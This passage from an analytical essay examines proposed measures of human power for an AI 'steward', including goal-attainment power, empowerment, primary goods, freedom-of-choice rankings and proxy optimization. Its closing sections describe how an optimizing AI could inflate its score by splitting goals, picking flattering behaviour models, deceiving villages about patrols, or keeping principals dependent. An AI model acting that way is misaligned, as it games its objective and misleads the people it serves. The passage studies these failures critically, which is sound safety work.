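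This is tidy, but it would not persuade someone who disliked the resulting ranking. Principals who are equally likely to adopt any of the four goals have a one in four chance of reaching their goal in both the second and the third case, though the measure puts the two cases 2 bits apart. The exponent also changes the order of the three options.

| Option | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
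| SELL | 0.58 bits | 0.10 bits | −0.23 bits |
| HOLD | 0.85 bits | 0.11 bits | −0.63 bits |
| ALLY | 0.93 bits | 0.39 bits | −0.03 bits |

The first column ranks the options by their average chance of success, as POWER does, but reliability preference rules it out. SELL overtakes HOLD at an exponent of about 2.04, so the recommended value only just keeps HOLD ahead.

### Combining people, periods and risks

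A measure for one person doesn't tell a steward what to do when it can help one principal at another's expense. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of everyone alive at a given time into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW),

summed over people, where ξ is a positive number that sets how much the measure favours those with least power. As someone's power grows, their term in the sum shrinks toward 0, so further gains to the very powerful hardly count.

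For example, suppose two people can each attain either of two goals for certain, so each has 1 bit. At ξ = 1, P is 0. If an AI takes away one person's choice, leaving them with 0 bits, their term alone is 1, and P is negative however much the other person gains. The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1 for this reason, to protect a person's last choice between two things. However, this protection is guaranteed only when one other person benefits. With three such people, the AI can raise P by taking away one person's choice if the other two each go from two goals they can attain for certain to five.

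In general, if one person loses their last choice, the gains of k other people who start with 1 bit each can never make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting that choice against gains to eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33. At that setting, the measure depends almost entirely on the power of whoever has the least. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme and connect it to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

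P also falls whenever someone is born, unless the newcomer has unlimited power, because each additional person adds a positive term to the sum in the formula. At ξ = 1, P is 1 for one person with 1 bit of power and 0 for two such people. A steward that maximized P would therefore have a reason to prevent births. For holders of value system A, every new digital mind would lower the score if such minds counted as people, and the minds' own power wouldn't matter if they didn't. The paper anticipates problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when the approach is applied on a very large scale.

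They then combine P over future periods and over the uncertain ways the future could go:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ].

Here E is the expected value, Pᵤ is the value of P after u periods, γᵣ is the AI's discount factor, and η and ρ set its aversion to uneven power over time and to uncertainty.

At these two steps, the axioms allow a formula that penalizes unevenness, one that rewards it, or a plain sum or average of bits. Heitzig and Potham penalize unevenness in both cases because they want the AI to even out power and reduce uncertainty.

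In an example with one person, two periods and no discounting by the AI, one plan leaves the person with 3 bits in each period. The other gives them 8 bits now and 0 later, because they use up all their options at once. The plain sum is 6 for the first plan and 8 for the second. With η and ρ at 1, however, the first plan scores 2 and the second about 0. People who hope to make one great decision and live with it might well want the second plan, while people who expect to keep changing their minds would want the first.

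Uncertainty works in the same way. For a single period, an even chance of 8 bits or 0 averages 4 bits, more than a sure 3, but with η and ρ at 1 the gamble is worth only about 1 bit. Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule applies here, since people can reasonably differ about how much weight the bad outcome deserves. The paper calls η, ρ, ζ and the two discount factors normative parameters, so it does not claim that mathematics determines their values.

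### A chain from power to empowerment

Empowerment and goal-attainment power are both measured in bits, but they are different quantities. Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-attainment power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice where every outcome is a goal, the person always picks the best action, and ζ is 1. For the switch that ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time, goal-attainment power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits.

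Heitzig then worked with Jaime Ruiz-Serra and Tomáš Gavenčiak on a more general connection in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They introduce a quantity that lies between the two, called goal revelation. It is the information, in bits, that an observer could gain about a person's goal by watching the path of states that results. If G is the goal, A the person's actions and X the path, their chain of bounds is

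F ≤ I(G; X) ≤ I(A → X) ≤ E.

I(G; X) is goal revelation. E is now the person's empowerment, in the version that counts whole paths and lets each action respond to earlier states. I(A → X) is the information that passes from the person's actual actions to the path. F is a lower bound on goal revelation, calculated from the person's goal-attainment power.

The derivation of F uses an observer who guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal they attained. If the person is equally likely to have any of N goals, and no path attains two of them, the guess is right at least 2^W/N of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts this success rate into an upper limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal. With two goals, each attained 90% of the time, and ζ = 1, at most 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so F is 0.53 bits.

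The second inequality holds because a person's goal can affect the world only through their actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way the person could behave, including how they actually behave.

High power therefore guarantees a minimum amount of revelation and a higher minimum of empowerment. The reverse isn't true, so an assistant that maximizes some form of empowerment, as the one in Myers and colleagues' kitchen game did, may not give a person high power.

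This paper is also a preprint. Its authors disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the mathematical derivations, drafted the text and wrote the code while one of them directed the work. Other instances of Claude and Google's Gemini looked for errors, and the authors take full responsibility. The proofs deserve independent checking, but readers can verify the two main counterexamples by hand.

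### The toggle board and the rewired interface

In the first counterexample, a person has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. A robot can connect the person's controls either to the doors or to a board of seven switches.

If the robot connects the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of the three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. But the doors don't respond, so the person can't reach any of the four goals. If the robot connects the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 paths, or 3.70 bits, and the person is certain to reach whichever of the four goals they choose.

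| Robot connects | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals attainable | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None | Minus infinity |
| Four doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four | 2 bits |

A robot that maximized empowerment would connect the board. Adding switches or steps makes the difference as large as we like. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think this is a realistic danger because human goals are few and coarse compared with everything an environment contains. For example, people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies.

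But the switches are worthless only because nobody put them in the goal family. Suppose we add seven goals, each to have a particular switch up. The board then makes seven goals attainable for certain, while the doors make only four attainable, so the board has more goal-attainment power, at 2.81 bits to 2. Almost everyone would think it silly to count the switches, but that is a judgement about which differences matter to people. Choosing a sensor for empowerment involves the same judgement.

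The second counterexample has two goals and an interface with two controls. Each control is meant for one goal, which it achieves 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. An observer therefore learns the person's goal in nine cases out of ten, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires and the person keeps using the control that used to serve their goal, an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the outcome as often as before. Revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but both capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0.

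An assistant that maximized revelation could not tell the two interfaces apart. Empowerment is also the same for both, since swapping the controls leaves the same outcomes available. Capability is lower with the swapped controls, but only if the behaviour model predicts that the person will keep using the wrong one. Most people would notice after a few attempts and switch, and under a model that predicted this, they would keep most of their capability. In that case the person has lost little, as the empowerment measure implies. If they could use the controls only once, for example to sell a forest, they would have no chance to learn.

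### Fifty thousand simulated states

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the quantities in a setting where neither problem could arise. They simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could choose among eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The person always chose the action most likely to attain their goal. They used an exponent of 1, which is simpler than the recommended 2 but leaves out the preference for reliability.

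The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the minimum F 0.274. In 57.8% of environments, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. In 41.8%, the state with the most goal revelation also had the highest F, and so the most goal-attainment power. The paper doesn't report how often the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal-attainment power, but the two measures' rankings of all 50 states had a correlation of 0.58.

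The paper compares the agreement to a coin flip, which is a little harsh, because two unrelated measures would agree on one state out of 50 only about 2% of the time. Most of the misses were also close, since the state with the highest F was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. But agreement fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes, and a steward's world has far more of both.

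They also propose a way to monitor revelation in systems that people already use, by estimating from past records how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many goals a typical path attains in total. With four goals, a success rate of 90% and one goal attained per path, people reveal at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. The method requires a record of what each person was pursuing, so it could help to check an assistant that carries out people's requests, but it can't be applied to a steward until its principals have decided what they want.

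### What the neutrality axiom leaves open

The neutrality axiom applies once there is a family of goals and a number for each goal. It doesn't restrict how anyone chooses the goals or arrives at the numbers.

Heitzig and Potham recognize the first problem, noting that the family may contain many variations of some goals and few of others, and that some goals are much broader than others. The near-copies that distorted POWER distort this measure faster, because squaring the chances of success gives extra weight to goals that are likely to be reached. Splitting A into two variants made the three options tie under POWER, but under this measure it puts SELL first, with 0.91 bits to ALLY's 0.64 and HOLD's 0.53.

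As an alternative, they suggest making every state of the world model a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The family of goals then depends on how finely the model divides the world, as POWER does. They do require every state to belong to at least one goal, which keeps power from falling below 0. As a result, even a world in which the forest is gone and the courts have collapsed must count as achieving someone's goal.

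Defining goals as sets of states also suits some value systems better than others. "The old forest is standing" fits the definition because it is either true or false, but "as many happy digital minds as possible" has no point at which it is attained. We could replace it with a series of thresholds, such as at least a million minds, at least two million and so on. Each threshold would count as a separate goal, so the influence of A on the ranking would depend on how many thresholds we chose.

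The only experiment with the measure so far is a small one in the 2025 paper. A person on a grid stood behind a locked door, and every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without any information about which cell the person wanted to reach. One would want an assistant to behave this way, but the goal family made the case easy because nobody had the goal of keeping the door locked, and the result depended on that.

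The other input, the behaviour model, gives the measure some of its most attractive features, because an AI that expects people to make mistakes will try to limit the harm. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. With nine options, they pick correctly 56% of the time and score 1.47 bits. With a hundred, they pick correctly 9% of the time and score −0.25 bits, so an AI that maximized the measure would offer about nine. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time. Asking once for confirmation raises their capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it very slightly because of the delay.

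In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham model people as expecting the worst from the AI in any respect where it has made no commitment. They explain that they chose this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, not because it was realistic. That may be good design, but it means the resulting number doesn't only measure what people can do.

A small change in the model can reverse the order of all three options. Suppose it predicts that people who want fair institutions would pursue them clumsily, and so reduces their chances by a third. SELL then comes first with −0.10 bits, followed by HOLD with −0.18 and ALLY with −0.22. An engineer could defend this prediction, since reforming a court is harder to plan than running a data centre. Nobody could check it against the principals' record, because they haven't yet tried either.

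## What a complete ranking has to assume

Goal-attainment power, like money, empowerment and POWER, gives a complete ranking, meaning that it ranks one of any two situations higher or rates them equal. This is convenient for a steward who has to choose between options. But completeness alone makes a measure favour some value systems over others, however carefully someone chooses the goals and the behaviour model.

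### Why only dominance is safe

Suppose every value system ranks all the options, and a measure does too. The measure's order of two options is consistent with a value system unless that system ranks them in the opposite order.

Let X and Y be two options that at least one value system distinguishes. If neither dominates the other, some value system prefers X and another prefers Y. This is because if none preferred X, Y would be at least as good as X for all of them and better for at least one, so Y would dominate. The same argument applies with X and Y swapped. Ranking either option first therefore contradicts some value system's preference, so a ranking that every value system accepts can put X above Y only if X dominates Y.

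The measure has to leave SELL and HOLD unranked against each other rather than rate them equal. Suppose the steward finds a small improvement to HOLD that raises all three chances from 0.60 to 0.61. The improved version dominates HOLD but not SELL, which is still better for A. If every pair without dominance counted as a tie, SELL would tie with both versions of HOLD, even though the improved one ranks higher. No numerical score can do that, because two things equal to a third are equal to each other.

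It must leave the other two pairs unranked as well. Ranking SELL above HOLD or above ALLY agrees with A but not with B or C, and ranking ALLY above HOLD agrees with C but not with A or B. Following the majority of the three value systems on each pair would put HOLD first, ALLY second and SELL last, whereas averaging their chances puts ALLY first.

Dominance settles more choices when the value systems have more in common. If three value systems chose between each pair of options independently and at random, one option would dominate the other in a quarter of pairs. With ten, this would happen in about one pair in 500. Christiano expects much more agreement because the same resources are useful for so many goals.

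Where dominance applies, it requires neither probabilities for the value systems nor a common scale of success. Splitting A into three variants doesn't change the result, because all three would rank the options as A does. A steward can use dominance to choose the cheaper of two identical machines, or to insure a forest on better terms. These decisions are routine, but a steward that managed large holdings for decades would face many of them.

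A single unusual value system can prevent the ranking from ordering two options. If the principals might come to believe that great wealth corrupts whoever holds it, then even selling an office block to the higher bidder is no longer better under every value system on the steward's list. The steward could leave that belief off the list, but then it would be deciding which values count.

### Goods that everyone is supposed to want

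John Rawls had a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own aims. They can't choose what would serve those aims, so Rawls gave them a list of primary goods, which are meant to be useful whatever else a person wants. They include liberties, opportunities, powers, income and wealth.

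Adina Schwartz objected in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) that Rawls's list of primary goods presupposes a view of the good life. She described a socialist who believes that people realize themselves through their work and that wealth beyond a modest amount interferes with this. Rawls had argued that it is still rational to want a larger share, because nobody has to accept more than they would like. But Schwartz's socialist can't avoid the harm by giving money away, because it comes partly from living in a society organized around the pursuit of wealth.

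Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls on Justice* (1973), granted that primary goods help with many plans of life, but argued that they help much less with a life that is possible only in a certain kind of community or if the whole society works toward a shared ideal. Money and liberty suit people who want to go their own way. Someone whose ideal needs everyone else's participation could have plenty of both and still have no prospect of living as they think people should.

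These objections are compatible with a list of goods that are useful to most people. But they refute the claim that a larger share is better on every view of life, so a steward that relied on that claim would be betting on which views its principals will reach. It might be a good bet, but if the principals turn out like Schwartz's socialist, they may object to how the steward made them rich, and they can't undo that by giving the money away.

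### Combining the goods into an index

Even people who want every good on the list need a way to trade one against another. Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, observes that choosing between two principles of justice is easy if one provides at least as much of every primary good and more of at least one. But if one provides more opportunity and less wealth, the people behind the veil of ignorance need an index, a single number for the whole bundle of goods.

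Rawls thought combining primary goods into a single index was less difficult than it looked, as passages collected in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey 2006) show. In his theory, basic liberties come first and are equal for all, so nobody has to weigh them against money. Better-off groups often have more of every remaining good, so the index matters mainly for the worst-off. For them, Rawls suggested asking which combination a representative member of the group would rationally prefer. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1973 that weighing several goods against each other was in principle as difficult as comparing different people's wellbeing, the problem primary goods were meant to avoid.

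Arrow proved, in his work on voting, that any rule that combines people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking and meets a few mild conditions must let one person's preferences always prevail. Plott (1978), in *Rawls's Theory of Justice*, and Douglas Blair (1988) later reached similar impossibility results for Rawls's theory. Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, proposed doing without the index. His version of Rawls's principle uses a partial ordering of people's prospects, which leaves some prospects unranked.

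Fleurbaey describes a dilemma posed by Richard Arneson. If the index weights goods the same way for everyone, people with unusual aims can complain that it measures how well off they are by someone else's idea of a good life. If the weights follow each person's own preferences, the index seems to become a measure of wellbeing, which Rawls wanted to avoid. Rawls accepted that choosing an index was "a moral and practical problem" and not a matter of accurate measurement. A steward's engineers could take the same view of their measure, but they would have to stop claiming it was value-neutral.

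### When having more of everything isn't enough

Amartya Sen suggested relying on the comparisons that don't need weights. His Tanner Lectures on the standard of living describe a "dominance partial ordering", in which a life with more of some valued thing and no less of any other has a higher standard of living. His "intersection approach" keeps every judgement that holds under all the possible weights and leaves the rest open. Sen's dominance differs from dominance between a steward's options, which depends on how good the options are for each value system rather than on amounts of goods.

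More of each good is better for a person who wants them all, but people with different aims are harder to compare. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, imagine a woman with 100 oranges and 1 apple and a man with 99 oranges and no apples. She has more of both fruits, but if she cares almost only about apples and he cares almost only about oranges, it seems wrong to say that she is better off.

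The comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose Ann mainly wants chips and prefers 40 chips with 20 hectares of forest to 20 chips with 40 hectares. Ben mainly wants forest and has the opposite preference, which would hold even if the amounts changed slightly.

| Better off | Worse off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann with 40 chips, 20 hectares | Ann with 20 chips, 40 hectares | Ann's own preference |
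| Ann with 20 chips, 40 hectares | Ben with 19 chips, 39 hectares | More of both goods |
| Ben with 19 chips, 39 hectares | Ben with 41 chips, 21 hectares | Ben's own preference |
| Ben with 41 chips, 21 hectares | Ann with 40 chips, 20 hectares | More of both goods |

Each row seems reasonable, but together they rank Ann's first situation above itself. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, studied this conflict between dominance and what they call minimal relativism, a modest respect for differences in what people or communities value. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove several versions of the conflict, including one that weakens dominance to the claim that someone with more of every good is at least as well off. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, call the general clash between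 an index of primary goods and people's own preferences the "indexing impasse".

Sen hoped that people's partial agreement would settle many comparisons. Fleurbaey's result limits that hope, because an index can follow both rules only if everyone ranks all the bundles it covers in the same order. A shared preference for more of everything isn't enough. Rawls later wrote that the index problem was insoluble unless people's plans of life required roughly the same kinds of primary goods.

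A steward can often avoid comparing Ann with Ben, because its principals will end up with one value system and can use that to judge its options. But the strategy-stealing argument depends on such a comparison, because it is about humans' influence relative to a rival with different goals. The circle means that "more of every resource" can't be a general definition of more influence. Humans could hold more chips, money and land than the rival and still not have enough of the one thing their values require.

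Both papers try to avoid this problem. Tungodden and Vallentyne compare people whose preferences have the same structure with the goods swapped. Suppose one person would trade two apples for an orange and another would trade two oranges for an apple. Then the first person with two apples and one orange is exactly as well off as the second with one apple and two oranges. This is fair between them, but few real people have preferences that mirror each other, and the method can't be used to compare anyone else.

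Fleurbaey shows that a complete index must rate everyone as equally well off, whatever they have, if it follows each person's preferences, ignores how strong they are, and considers only how people rate the bundles they actually hold. He would drop the last restriction and allow comparisons with a reference bundle. The index would then rank people by how many copies of that bundle they consider as good as what they have, with a higher number meaning better off.

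The choice of reference bundle can decide who ranks higher. Suppose that Ann values a chip three times as much as a hectare, Ben values a hectare three times as much as a chip, and each has 10 chips and 2 hectares. If the reference is one chip with one hectare, Ann's holding is worth 8 copies to her and Ben's is worth 4 to him. If the reference is a single chip, Ann's is worth about 10.7 and Ben's is worth 16, because he would need 6 more chips to make up for losing his 2 hectares. Fleurbaey treats such choices as matters of fairness. He might use an equal share of everything available as the reference, on the view that people have a right to it. That argument is sensible for a society dividing its goods, but it relies on a moral claim that some value systems would reject.

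### Counting what someone could choose

Economists who study freedom of choice have tried ranking people's sets of options without asking what the options are worth. Pattanaik and Xu (2016), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, first published in 1990, proved that three axioms lead to a very simple ranking:

1. Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either one alone.
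3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Only one transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks sets by the number of options they contain. Suppose the owner of a valley might be able to farm it, keep it as forest or dam it. By the first axiom, being able only to farm it offers as much freedom as being able only to keep the forest. By the third, the two sets stay equal if we add the dam to both. Exchanging one option for another therefore never changes how much freedom a set offers. Since we can turn any set into any other of the same size by exchanging one option at a time, all sets of the same size rank equally. The second and third axioms together ensure that each further option adds freedom.

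This is valuable because it traces a crude-looking rule to three assumptions that people can examine separately. It also applies to empowerment, which ranks positions by the number of distinguishable outcomes when the effects of actions are certain.

The usual objection concerns options that are nearly the same. By the first axiom, a traveller who can only take the train has as much freedom as one who can only take a blue bus. If both can also take a red bus, the third axiom requires that they still have equal freedom. But the first traveller can now choose between a train and a bus, while the second can choose only the colour of the bus. Most people would say the first traveller gained more freedom.

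Counting similar options as one, or measuring how widely the options range, requires the same judgement about which differences matter as choosing a sensor for empowerment. The first axiom is just as hard for a steward to accept. If freedom means only having a choice, a valley that can only be a forest and a valley that can only be a waste dump offer equal freedom. But that equality would not justify a steward in leaving its principals with the dump.

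### Flexibility as a list of future tastes

In 1979, David Kreps started with someone who already ranks sets of options and asked what that person must be assuming about the future. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) explains his idea with someone who has to pick a restaurant menu now for a dinner several months away. If she knew what she would want, she could judge each menu by its best dish. Because she doesn't know, she values the flexibility of a longer menu.

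Kreps required the ranking of menus to be complete and consistent, and a longer menu never to be worse than a shorter one contained in it. He also required that if some extra dishes add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks each menu x as if by the score

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s).

Here U(b, s) is the value of dish b to someone with taste s. For each possible future taste s, we take the value of the best dish on the menu, and then we add up these values.

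POWER has the same form. The menu contains the plans available from a state, the tastes are reward functions, and each reward function contributes the value of its best plan, weighted by its probability. The average chance of success for A, B and C also has this form if each figure in the example is the highest chance of success possible under that value system after SELL, HOLD or ALLY.

Judging a menu by the value system it serves worst breaks Kreps's last condition. Suppose a menu contains nothing for people who love forests and nothing for people who want fair courts. Adding a forest doesn't raise the lowest score, because those who want courts still get nothing. But if the menu already has a fair court, adding a forest does raise the lowest score.

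Kreps's theorem shows that if a steward ranks sets of options by flexibility and the ranking meets his conditions, the steward behaves as though it had a list of values, even if nobody ever wrote one down. This is true even if the steward ranks sets by counting their options. Dekel and colleagues give two different lists of tastes that each produce the same ranking as counting when there are three options, such as the three uses of the valley.

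| Use of the valley | First list: three tastes | Second list: three tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Forest | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Dam | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

With the first list, any single use scores 4, any two score 5 and all three score 6. With the second, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. The order is the same, even though everyone on the first list has one favourite and no preference between the other two uses, while everyone on the second has a definite second choice.

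To tell which list a person is using, Dekel and colleagues let menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers the farm for certain or a coin toss between the forest and the dam. Adding a coin toss between the farm and the forest leaves the score at 5 with the first list but raises it from 4.5 to 5 with the second, so people using different lists would now choose differently. They prove that under mild conditions only one relevant list of future tastes is consistent with someone's choices, provided that each taste values a lottery at its average. Technical complications arise if the list is infinite. In principle, an auditor who saw enough of a steward's choices could work out which value systems it was acting for, even if its designers had never listed any.

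The auditor still couldn't tell how likely the steward considered each value system. Suppose one engineer gives A, B and C equal probabilities and values success at each equally. Another gives A a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, but values success at A half as much as success at B or C. For each engineer, probability times the value of success is the same for all three systems, so their stewards would make identical choices. Dekel and colleagues point out that anyone can change the probabilities by rescaling the utilities. The auditor therefore can't tell from a steward's choices among menus whether its designers favoured a value system by making it more probable or by scoring its success more generously. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) tries to separate beliefs from tastes by letting choices between menus depend on outside information.

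Kreps's result doesn't show that undecided principals ought to value flexibility in this way, either. Dekel and colleagues drop his requirement that adding options never makes a menu worse, because people sometimes want fewer options to avoid temptation or to make a credible commitment. Principals might prefer that their steward never acquire the means to blackmail a city, even if some of their possible future selves would use those means.

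### Taylor and Carter on amounts of freedom

Philosophers have had a similar argument about freedom. Charles Taylor, in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), criticized the idea that people are free only to the extent that nobody stops them from acting. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Most people in London don't worship in public, but all of them have to stop at red lights. If we just counted the acts each country prevents, Albania might rank as freer.

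Taylor considered this absurd. A ban on worship is a grave loss of freedom and a traffic light hardly counts as one, because religion is central to many people's lives and driving through a junction without stopping is not. On his view, we can't compare amounts of freedom until we have judged which purposes matter. He added that people can be mistaken about their own purposes, so asking them wouldn't always settle the comparison.

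Ian Carter defended a value-free measure in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argued that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do. People are ignorant and fallible, and they can't predict which of their options will matter, so they have reason to want freedom in general. If we weighted each option by its importance, Carter thought, the total would only reflect our judgements about those options. It would not measure the amount of freedom that people have reason to want when they can't make such judgements.

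Carter therefore proposed measuring the physical extent of the actions open to a person, taking account of which actions they could perform together and how likely others would be to prevent them. Combinations matter in the Albanian case because someone who stops at a red light can still do nearly everything else that day, whereas a government that stamps out religion also has to stop people from meeting, publishing, teaching and travelling. A careful count might then show, as Taylor held, that Albania was much less free.

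That reply works for the example, but only because the more serious restriction is also the physically more extensive one. A law could forbid a single short prayer and almost nothing else. Physically, this would be a tiny restriction, but some believers would find it worse than losing the right to drive. Measuring physical extent also favours large movements over small ones. A signature on a treaty can set an army in motion, and a measure that includes consequences would count how much the soldiers move, but not whether they are leaving for war or going home.

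Taylor's argument defeats any claim that a physical count tracks how much people's freedoms matter to them, but it doesn't show that the count is meaningless. We can count books even though some are unreadable. Carter makes a good case that people who don't know what they will want, such as undecided principals, have reason to value freedom in general. But that doesn't give all of them a reason to accept his way of measuring it. Principals who came to care about one short prayer would have no reason to be glad that their steward had traded the freedom to say it for the use of a much larger car park.

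## What goes wrong when an AI maximizes the measure

A count of freedoms that omits the freedom to say one short prayer could still be a good guide to which countries are free. Similarly, a steward's measure might be wrong about a few plans and right about nearly all the others. Whether the measure is safe to maximize would then depend on how hard the steward searches for plans that score well.

Suppose a measure scores 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly but gives a very high score to the other, which would ruin the principals. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless they come from a named source.) A steward that picks the highest-scoring of ten plans will choose a ruinous one about 1% of the time. If it considers 10,000 plans, it will almost certainly choose one. The measure is equally accurate in both cases. An auditor who checked it on 100 random plans would have a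 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

### What the measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimizing an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. Each attribute has a minimum value. The attributes all draw on limited resources, so a state s is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function c rises with every attribute.

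Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An equal balance gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. If the proxy contains only revenue and quality, and no amount can fall below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, or 14.1 in total. In their simulation, total value rose at first but later fell below its starting level. The eventual loss occurred whichever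 two attributes they put in the proxy.

A second theorem concerns how far value can fall. It assumes that, for every level of value, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or makes the world worse than that level. Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value down to any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy allows the robot to avoid this outcome.

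Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a smaller example to show what these conditions leave open. A world contains an amount x of happiness and an amount y of beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The value of the world is x + y, which is at most about 6.6, when x and y are both about 3.3. An optimizer that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because there was less beauty to lose.

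Compactness holds in this example, so it doesn't guarantee that optimizing a proxy leaves people worse off. Neth also considers compactness too strict, since it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy be above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than today's. When this condition holds, fully maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing, although the result doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

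Both papers assume one true standard of value, but undecided principals have several candidates. If the steward's measure leaves out forests, principals who come to want wild nature fit Neth's condition, because a world with no forest left is worse for them than today's, while principals who come to want digital minds may lose nothing. Neth suggests that people could spend resources to find and maximize what they really value if they would lose more by using a proxy. Undecided principals can't get that information yet, however much they spend.

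If the measure leaves out a feature, the steward has a reason to reduce that feature only when doing so frees something it can use, so a forest on land with no other use might survive. An average over many goals will probably leave out fewer features than money does. But if a goal is missing from the list, the average will also leave out anything that only that goal requires.

### Changing what the measure counts

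A steward can also raise its score by changing the inputs to the calculation. Goal-attainment power is the logarithm of a weighted count of the goals a person could reach. Under HOLD, where goals A, B and C each have a 0.6 chance, it is 0.11 bits. If the steward divided each goal into eight variants, each with the same 0.6 chance, the score would rise to 3.11 bits. Improving the principals' real position could never raise it that much, because the score would be only 1.58 bits even if all three goals were certain.

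Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separate list of goals is open to manipulation as well as honest mistakes. Using every state of the world model as a goal doesn't prevent manipulation, because a steward that helps build the model can describe in more detail whatever its principals already control.

Whether this raises the score depends on which goal family is used to calculate it. If the steward judges every plan by today's family, lengthening the family later adds nothing. But if its developers train it to raise the figure in next year's report, and it helps write next year's family, training would reward it for making the family longer. This would happen even if everyone involved thought they were only making the family more thorough.

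The behaviour model, which predicts how people would pursue each goal, is harder to check. Ten models might fit the principals' past behaviour equally well but differ on how competently the principals would run a court system. A steward that used whichever model gave the highest score would overestimate its principals. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking" and are particularly worried about it in models of human behaviour. They also point out that predictions can affect what they predict. If the steward expects nobody to use the courts, it may stop funding them, and then nobody will be able to use them.

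The steward could also change what people believe. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might mislead people about each other's behaviour when the truth would make people's goals harder to attain. For example, two villages might share a forest that each would secretly log unless it believed the other was patrolling. A steward could save the forest by falsely telling each village that the other had sent patrols. The villagers' measured power to keep the forest would rise, but that power would depend on a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others and what the AI's own model predicts.

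### Control that nobody can use

A steward might make 10,000 trades a day and let its principals veto each one. If a log records every decision, an empowerment calculation based on it gives them 10,000 bits of control. But if they have time to understand only 50 trades a day, they can make at most 50 informed decisions. They can still stop any of the other 9,950 trades, but they don't know which ones they should stop.

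Measures that include a realistic behaviour model handle this better, because they predict that people will make mistakes when they have too many options. But the steward can avoid the resulting penalty by offering advice. Suppose the principals have two possible goals and a 0.9 chance of attaining either with the steward's help, but only 0.2 without it. The steward could instead teach them enough to have a 0.7 chance with or without its help. A measure that assumes the steward will always be available and honest scores keeping them dependent higher than teaching them.

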